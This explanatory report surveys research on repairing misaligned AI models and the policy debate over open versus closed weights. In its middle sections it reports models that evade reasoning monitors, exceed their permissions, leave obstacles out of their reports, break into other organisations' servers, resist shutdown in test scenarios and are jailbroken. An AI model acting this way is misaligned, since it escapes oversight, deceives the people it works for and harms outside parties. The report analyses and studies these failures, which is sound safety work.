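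Researchers outside OpenAI have since found much the same mechanism in four open-weight models (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). By turning up single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Turning the features down in misaligned models brought the rate of such answers back to near normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

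### Ten faults and a team of automated researchers

Wang and colleagues repaired a fault that they had created. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on ten faults that ordinary models already had, including deception, sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came from work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

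For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a repair for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model on one processor, looked at the score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

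The score measured how much of the remaining gap a method closed. If a model is honest in 40% of test cases and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but an overall score of zero. This stopped the agents from scoring well by fixing only one narrow version of a fault.

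For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents did not know about. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with humans is less fair than it looks. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results. The agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised its score a little. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, and the unequal number of attempts probably doesn't matter to a developer who wants a fault fixed.

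The repaired models also did worse on a test of following precise instructions. Scores fell for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The study still counted these methods as preserving ability, because its check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company would notice if its product became that much worse at doing what customers asked.

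Because the target models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues also tried to repair one of Anthropic's own models. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training examples but not invent new training methods, and it had to address all ten faults together because fixing one can make another worse. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used roughly 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

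This is the nearest thing to a public test of whether a maker can retrain a leading closed model quickly. The result is encouraging, but three things make it less impressive. The early version had already had some alignment training, so Sonnet accounts for only part of the 65%. Sonnet was also optimizing for a higher score on the same kind of audit that produced the figure. And Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of their repairs would survive the long period of further reinforcement learning that commercial models normally go through.

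An agent also needs a test before it can improve a score, so the method can't help with faults that no one has thought to measure. Anthropic met this problem after its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. It looked for a single root cause but found none, and admitted that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking puzzle with no permitted solution. If a future model has the same fault, agents like Chen's will have these tests to work with.

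### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Some repairs never touch the model. The simplest is an extra instruction. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how far a short one can shift behaviour that many researchers fear, such as avoiding shutdown or making copies of oneself. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find such steps useful.)

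He used 76 written scenarios and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. At the end of each scenario, he added a few lines that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. Another AI model judged the answers. He measured steerability as the share of worrying answers with the first ending minus the share with the second.

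In the 30-billion-weight version trained to follow instructions, worrying answers fell from 81.69% to 2.82%. That is a drop of nearly 79 points, compared with only about 35 points for the same model without that training, so training a model to follow instructions made it easier to steer. The larger models were no harder to control than the smaller ones.

The experiment was very small. The percentages fit counts out of 71 answers, so 2.82% would be two answers and the smaller model's 4.23% would be three. Hoscilowicz rightly warns against reading anything into differences that size. About a fifth of the large model's answers with the second ending were refusals, so it was sometimes safe because it refused the request.

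A 79-point gap is too big to be chance, but the fault remains, because the model that gave two worrying answers would give dozens if somebody changed the ending. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steerability, the builder's power to get the behaviour it wants, from unauthorised steerability, an attacker's power to get behaviour the builder forbids. A builder wants a lot of the first and little of the second, but with open weights the two tend to come together. He concludes that keeping the weights private and selling access through an API is currently the only widely used way to separate them. This supports defenders of closed models, although he grants that attackers can still steer a closed model with prompts.

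A more ambitious patch corrects an agent's actions. Most guardrails can only block an action, which is sometimes dangerous itself. If the AI steering a car refuses to act as the car approaches an obstacle, the car will crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

ReGuard relies on an idea from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines within limits. Take the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, and count it as negative after a crash. For any plan, what matters is the smallest distance the car reaches along the way. The safety value of a situation is that smallest distance under the best available plan:

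value = maximum over plans of (minimum over time of the distance to failure)

Suppose steering left would bring the car within two metres of an obstacle and driving straight would hit it. The value is then two, because a safe plan exists. If every plan ended in a crash, the value would be negative and no guardrail could help. When the agent proposes an action, ReGuard estimates the value that would remain after it. ReGuard allows the action if the estimate is above zero and otherwise substitutes an action of its own. It therefore has to step in while there is still time to recover, which a filter that looks only one step ahead often fails to do.

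The researchers trained ReGuard from a small open-weight model by letting it practise in a simulator. When it drove a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-4o, without special training, did so safely in 31.7% of runs, and GPT-5, set to think as little as possible, in 39.5%. A version with perfect information about the road reached 85.2%, so ReGuard came fairly close to the best this method could do.

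ReGuard is far from ready to be a product. It failed on nearly a fifth of its trips, which is too often for a car that carries people, even on a difficult course. It also detected only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. In a second experiment, it had to keep an online shopping cart within a $50 budget. It succeeded from seven of eight starting points, no better than GPT-4o.

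The method also needs a simulator that reliably detects failures. This is feasible when failure means hitting an obstacle or exceeding a budget, but it would be much harder for an agent that handles a company's email, where people may not agree on what counts as a failure. Where the method works, the same guardrail can protect different agents, and the person who installs it doesn't need access to the agents' weights.

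### GPT-6 Astra: better behaviour, less readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after changing several stages of its training to improve alignment, from the text the model first learned from to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own simulation, which was based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and that it was better at staying within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

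A model that behaves better on average can still behave worse in one kind of situation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that AISI, an outside tester, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a victim's software suppliers, though only in simulations.

The long-term worry is monitoring, which OpenAI reported had become harder. Models like Astra write out reasoning before they act, and OpenAI uses other AI models to read it and flag signs of trouble. The Stack quotes Astra's system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well these monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, and it sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to.

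OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks rules less often overall. That is a fair defence of Astra as it was in September, but it is less reassuring about later models, because a company has to find a fault before it can train it out, and reading a model's reasoning has been one of the best ways to find faults. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Mint reported that monitoring also detected an agent that reached the internet during a training run on 20 September. The system raised an alert after 15 minutes, although OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run.

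Astra also depends less on written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. Transformer reported AISI's finding that the model could, without writing out any steps, solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, and that it was roughly ten times better at this than Sol.

The reason Astra writes out less of its reasoning is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design in which the model passes its work through the same internal layers repeatedly. Safety researchers told Fortune that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. According to Axios, OpenAI disputed a report that a new technique had made Astra's thinking less transparent, and said that Astra wrote out less of its reasoning, but unintentionally. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,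 expects monitoring to keep getting harder whatever the cause.

OpenAI now describes alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. That makes sense for a company whose models are becoming better behaved and harder to read, but it relies more on tests of behaviour, which *Sleeper Agents* gave people reason to distrust.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

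On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means slacking off when a task becomes difficult. The same persistence probably made it more likely to push past a limit. OpenAI had seen an extreme version of this in July, when agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks ended up inside Hugging Face's servers. Training a model to keep going doesn't entirely conflict with training it to stop and ask,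 but the model has to learn when to do each, and GPT-6.1 Astra evidently hadn't learned this well enough.

This was a close to ideal way to stop a faulty model, because OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model and didn't have to roll anything back. On 17 November, 50 days later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 with further training or developed a separate model.

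OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. For example, an agent that can't get one part of a program to run might report the job as done without mentioning that part. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The company was still investigating the cause when it released GPT-6.2, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

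The model was also easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI responded by adjusting the model's threshold for refusing high-risk requests. Separately, it tightened the default limits on hacking-related help, which made the model less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 and not with the shelved model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault it removed in those 50 days. The fault may have become much milder, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi drew a gloomier conclusion from the similar scores on alignment tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he takes a steady score as a sign of losing ground. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, but two other results in the card make his view more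 plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Monitors also had more trouble catching it in some tests.

### Who could have made each repair

Closing a model limits who can attempt a repair, but hardly any of these results depend on whether a model is closed. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and in four models that anyone can download. Shallow refusals and planted faults come from the way models learn. Reasoning could become as hard to read in an open-weight model if its developer used the same techniques.

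| Repair | What it changes | Could an outsider do it to a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples after bad training (Wang and colleagues) | Weights | Only to a private copy, if the maker sells fine-tuning |
| Turning down a harmful feature (Vetter and colleagues) | Activity inside the model as it runs | No |
| Training methods found by agents (Chen and colleagues) | Weights | Mostly no; some might work through paid fine-tuning |
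| An added instruction (Hoscilowicz) | The prompt | Yes, in the outsider's own product |
| Correcting an agent's actions (Pandya and colleagues) | What the agent does | Yes, for agents the outsider runs |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Who can use the model | No |

A business with a suitable simulator could put something like ReGuard around its own Claude agents now, but this would not help anyone else who uses Claude.

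The experiments weaken the claim that makers can't train faults away. A maker with full access can now often reduce measurable faults cheaply, and probably faster than most companies test and release a new version. The experiments give much less reason for confidence about hidden faults. Here the maker of a closed model has an advantage, because it can read the model's full reasoning while customers usually see a summary, but it may be losing that advantage. If the reasoning stops being informative, the maker will have to look inside the model, as researchers already do with open weights.

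Outsiders can help develop repairs. Chen and colleagues developed most of theirs on small models that anyone can download, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already published the code for an earlier agent that trains away faults such as sycophancy and political bias. A researcher with one good processor can look for a repair on an open-weight model and publish it, but only Anthropic could have tried one on an unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

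## How developers, coalitions and laws weigh the two risks

Anthropic could try to retrain an early version of Opus because it had kept the weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned since 2023 about what a developer gives up by publishing them. In July 2026 hundreds of other companies signed a letter defending open weights. Both sides accept that guardrails on closed models fail and that nobody can take published weights back, but they disagree about which is worse.

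### Amodei's case for control

At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Amodei said that a company that controls its model can respond to misuse by altering the model, changing what it will do or cutting off the user. A company that releases a model "in an uncontrolled manner" can do none of this, he said, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He thought the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks and saw room for small and medium ones, but he worried about the next two or three years, especially the risk of biological weapons.

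He told the senators that companies would probably test a model, conclude that it was safe and turn out to be wrong, perhaps repeatedly, so they needed a way to recall or modify it. This argument is stronger than the claim that closed models are safe, because it doesn't depend on guardrails working. A jailbreak is evidence that a closed model isn't safe, which is a reason to want a way to recall it.

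In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei said he had never wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He thought this would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thought the tests should determine whether open weights add to the danger. The testing would have to include China to be effective, and he considered this possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

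Biology worries him because attack may be much faster than defence. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would mostly help the attackers.

Amodei did not explain what should happen to a model that fails its tests. The maker of a closed model could add classifiers and release it anyway, but this wouldn't work for published weights, so the same test could block many more open releases than closed ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, called Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei's praise for harmless models might then apply to few of the best ones.

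### The July 2026 letter

Microsoft posted the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Hugging Face but not Anthropic.

The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models about as capable as attackers' models, and that many independent teams can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and the models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a country relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

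The last point is the strongest, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. The point about undetected failures also has some support, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks before anyone outside the company could have known. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, so outsiders can sometimes see the effects of a failure without access to the model.

The claim about fixing weaknesses is true but incomplete. Perplexity retrained R1, but only people who downloaded the new version got the repair. The signatories offer no way to stop a dangerous open-weight model after release. They ask the government to provide computing power, shared data and evaluation tools and to avoid "premature restrictions", but they don't say when a restriction would no longer be premature.

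Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Whether defenders benefit more may well depend on the field. In software, an open model helped Hugging Face when it was the victim of an attack. A company can also often patch a hole in its software within days of learning about it, while nothing comparable exists for a new virus.

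### Who can be cut off?

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that revocation, the power Amodei values most, applies only to a laboratory's own customers because it is part of an API contract and not a feature of the model. He added that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are mostly outside Washington's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

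Anthropic has banned users over possible biological weapons work, so he is wrong that those people were never customers. But a banned user can switch to the next best model, and how much the ban achieves depends on how much worse that model is. In mid-2026, AISI estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months, which is a real obstacle, but the gap is shrinking.

Krikorian also argues that power is moving from the model to the "harness", the software around it that determines what it can open, remember and do. Two developers could use the same open model, one to run a scam-call operation and the other to run a nurses' advice line. Whoever controls the harness can often stop a harmful action without changing the model's weights. If a closed laboratory owns the harness too, the customer loses that option as well. Krikorian advises developers to keep a second model ready, and Hugging Face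 gave much the same advice after the attack.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the idea that APIs are safer "a hoax" because he thinks their guardrails are too weak. Companies with closed models complain about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Delangue (2026) argued that if these companies can't stop small teams from distilling their models through APIs, they certainly can't stop criminals or hostile states, which are more sophisticated.

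Delangue's argument doesn't quite follow. Distillation consists of many ordinary questions, so no single request has to look suspicious. But someone who wants help with a pathogen eventually has to ask about it or something close to it, and many criminals are less skilled than a small team of AI engineers. Delangue would have a stronger argument if he claimed only that skilled attackers can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. Companies can't count the attackers they miss, so neither he nor Anthropic can easily show how often this happens.

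### What each side sells

All these people have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Krikorian cites a Mozilla report that found open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, so they are cheap competition. Amodei's other two proposals, stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* describes accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business.

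On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the commentator thezvi, attributed the campaign by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, partly to commercial reasons. Hugging Face has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to the introduction to the interview *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Mozilla, which signed the letter, has built its reputation on open software. OpenAI is harder to place because it mainly sells closed models but has also published gpt-oss. It was not among the first companies to sign, and Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned how genuine the support was.

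The most useful statements are probably those that go against a party's own interest. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, though he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. The signatories want as few restrictions as possible, but they admitted that no one can control weights once they are released.

### Tiered release and Scott Alexander's wait

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on its demonstrated safety. A developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that it could deal with the risks, and could share more capable models under narrower conditions. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before release, while release can still be prevented.

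Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely releases something similar. They found no widely adopted standard for this decision, and no means of checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Licences don't solve this problem either; Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

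Tests before release measure what people can get out of a model at that time, but people keep finding better methods. For example, developers have used a small amount of extra training to teach ordinary chat models to reason at length. A model placed in a harmless tier could therefore become too capable for that tier after people already have copies.

Alexander is neutral about open weights. He thinks they probably won't last, but he doesn't want to ban them in advance. He fears that without them, users might end up more like serfs of the AI companies than free farmers. He also expects misuse to give some warning, because AI will make a biological attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and governments will panic and act after a first small attack with AI's help. He would rather save political effort for a hostile superintelligence, which would try to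 give no warning.

He admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. The other weakness of waiting is that a ban after the first attack could not recall the model used in it, though it could stop the release of stronger ones. The world would then be left with the model that doubled the danger. Waiting is therefore more defensible than it first sounds, as long as people can't turn the old weights into something much worse and foreign developers also stop.

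### Would a laboratory see it first?

Safety researchers also disagree about where people would first lose control of an AI system. One view is that this would happen in a closed laboratory, because closed laboratories have the most capable models. The laboratories could then warn everyone else and use their better-behaved models to help defend against dangerous open ones. Alexander similarly counts on closed developers having a lead of about six months.

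Sceptics doubt that the warning would come or that anyone would act on it. A laboratory might keep quiet, nobody has agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, and other developers might continue publishing weights. Governments would have less than a year to agree on rules before open models caught up. Someone running a downloaded model at home may also take no precautions, whereas a laboratory usually takes some.

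The OpenAI incident partly supports each side's argument. A dangerous failure did appear first in a closed laboratory. But seeing a failure first is of limited use if the staff don't recognise it, and OpenAI's public account came too late to warn the victim.

### Access between open and closed

Developers have several options between publishing a model's weights and letting outsiders see only its answers. These options address particular premises of the argument against closed models.

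Staged release widens access step by step, so that the developer can stop if something goes wrong. It limits how many people are exposed when guardrails first fail. In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and published the largest nine months later. More recently, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos 5, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. The developer of a closed model can reverse every stage. Releasing open weights is irreversible, so the earlier stages need to last long enough to reveal problems. Amazon's researchers needed at most three days to find a way past Fable's guardrails, but an American government institute measured R1's weakness to hijacking eight months after DeepSeek released it. A two-week delay would have been long enough to find the first problem but not the second.

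Verified access is a response to the complaint that guardrails block the wrong people. Paid fine-tuning lets customers change a closed model in limited ways, so it is not entirely true that only the maker can change one.

Giving outside auditors deep access addresses the claim that outsiders lack the access and skill to help. An auditor with an ordinary account can ask the model questions and read its answers. With deeper access, the auditor can also read the model's full reasoning, examine its internal activity, retrain a copy, look through training records and interview staff. With some of this access, the researchers from METR and Redwood were able to correct OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, which a customer could not have done.

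But OpenAI set the limits of their review, and auditors can't fix the problems they find. They can recommend that a company retrain or withdraw a model, but the company can refuse. To answer the premise that only the maker can change a closed model, auditors, or a regulator they advise, would need the power to block a release or pause a service.

### The EU's duties and powers

The EU AI Act comes closest to this. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

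The provider of such a model must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition, which covers failures that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
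- serious harm to property or the environment

Grok's sexualised images of real people would probably meet this definition, since they affected fundamental rights. GPT-4o's flattery would meet it only if someone came to serious harm. A jailbreak found by a friendly researcher generally would not, and neither would a refusal to help a company under attack, unless the delay caused serious damage. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents was narrower still. It covered incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and left out the separate duty for models with systemic risk.

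Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives open-source developers a limited exemption. If a model has a free and open-source licence and its weights are public, the provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or supply information to businesses that build on the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and must publish information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk because, according to the Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence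 isn't enough reason to exempt them.

This limit is appropriate, since the licence of an open-weight model capable of widespread harm does not make the model less dangerous. But it also means that the Commission can order the recall of such models, which are the published models that developers are least able to retrieve.

### California, New York and Washington

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to have a way to fully shut down a model in place before they began training it. Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, so the final text limited the requirement to models under the developer's own control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

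Its successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they will respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, but it might still have qualified under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

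New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Neither law would have helped much with the longest delay in July, because both deadlines depend on the company knowing or having reason to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI lost most of its time before it understood what its alarms meant.

| Rule | Reporting a failure | Stopping the model | Repairing it |
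|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | To the AI Office without undue delay | The Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Providers must reduce systemic risks, and the Commission may request specific measures |
| SB 53 (California) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No general power | No specific duty |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Within 72 hours | No general power | No specific duty |
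| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Within 72 hours | Developers would have needed a way to shut down models they controlled | No specific duty |

The federal position has changed several times. President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Six months later, Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. By July 2026 some of his officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, though Alexander wrote the following month that they had not explicitly asked for a full ban. Amodei welcomed the administration's recent moves towards safety testing.

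That summer two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to thezvi, this was a day after reports that the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, was telling diplomats to play down talk of an American "tech kill switch". Rubio had cause to worry, because an off switch that reassures American officials also gives a foreign hospital a good reason to avoid American models, especially after the suspension of Fable.

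The federal government has so far found closed models easier to act against than open ones. It used export controls to get Fable switched off, but those rules generally exempt technology that anyone can freely obtain. Publishing a model's weights may therefore put it beyond the government's legal reach as well as its developer's control.

### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

The Act defines recalling an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. The Act has no separate definition of recall for models. If the Commission applies the same definition to them, a developer of open weights might satisfy a recall request by making a serious attempt, even if many copies remain in use.

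If the Commission asked Z.ai to recall GLM-5.2, Z.ai could delete its own download page, ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove their copies, warn the businesses it knew were using the model, and publish a safer replacement. These steps would reduce the model's use considerably, because GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware and many users therefore reach it through hosting companies, most of which would comply. New users would find the model harder to get, and honest businesses would have a reason to switch to the replacement.

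It would do little to stop people from keeping private copies. Some of the remaining copies would also be hard to identify, because people alter models and publish them under new names. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had dealt with consumer recalls as a state attorney general, complained at the 2023 hearing that many people ignored them. Car owners who ignore a recall still want working brakes, whereas someone who uses an open model to write malware sees its missing refusals as an advantage.

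A closed model, by contrast, can be recalled almost completely, as Fable was. This is the clearest legal advantage of closed models, but it benefits the public only if the authority that orders the recall is right about the danger.

### Is a company ever obliged to repair a model?

Stopping a model and repairing it are separate duties, and lawmakers have paid much more attention to the first. At the 2023 hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed connecting them. If a system broke certain rules, the government would force its maker to recall it until the company could show that the system would never break them again. Companies would have a strong reason to understand how their models work, because those unable to show this might go out of business. Russell added that companies would first need a duty to report failures.

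The suspension of Fable worked a little like this, although Anthropic's new classifier still didn't block every attempt at the jailbreak. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never repeat a fault, so a strict version of Russell's rule would keep almost every recalled model off the market. A workable version would need to specify how rare a failure must become and who checks.

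The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. If a provider offers specific measures during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. A binding offer could force a company to retrain a model or improve a classifier, but with an open-weight model the repair would reach only people who chose to install it. The Act also requires corrective action for faulty high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed those duties.

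Many of the faults that annoy or endanger customers fall below these thresholds. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain to the European Commission if they think the provider has broken its duties, for example by withholding required information or failing to report a serious incident. A company whose product stops working because its supplier made a classifier too strict would struggle to show such a breach. It would have to persuade the supplier to loosen the classifier or find another model.
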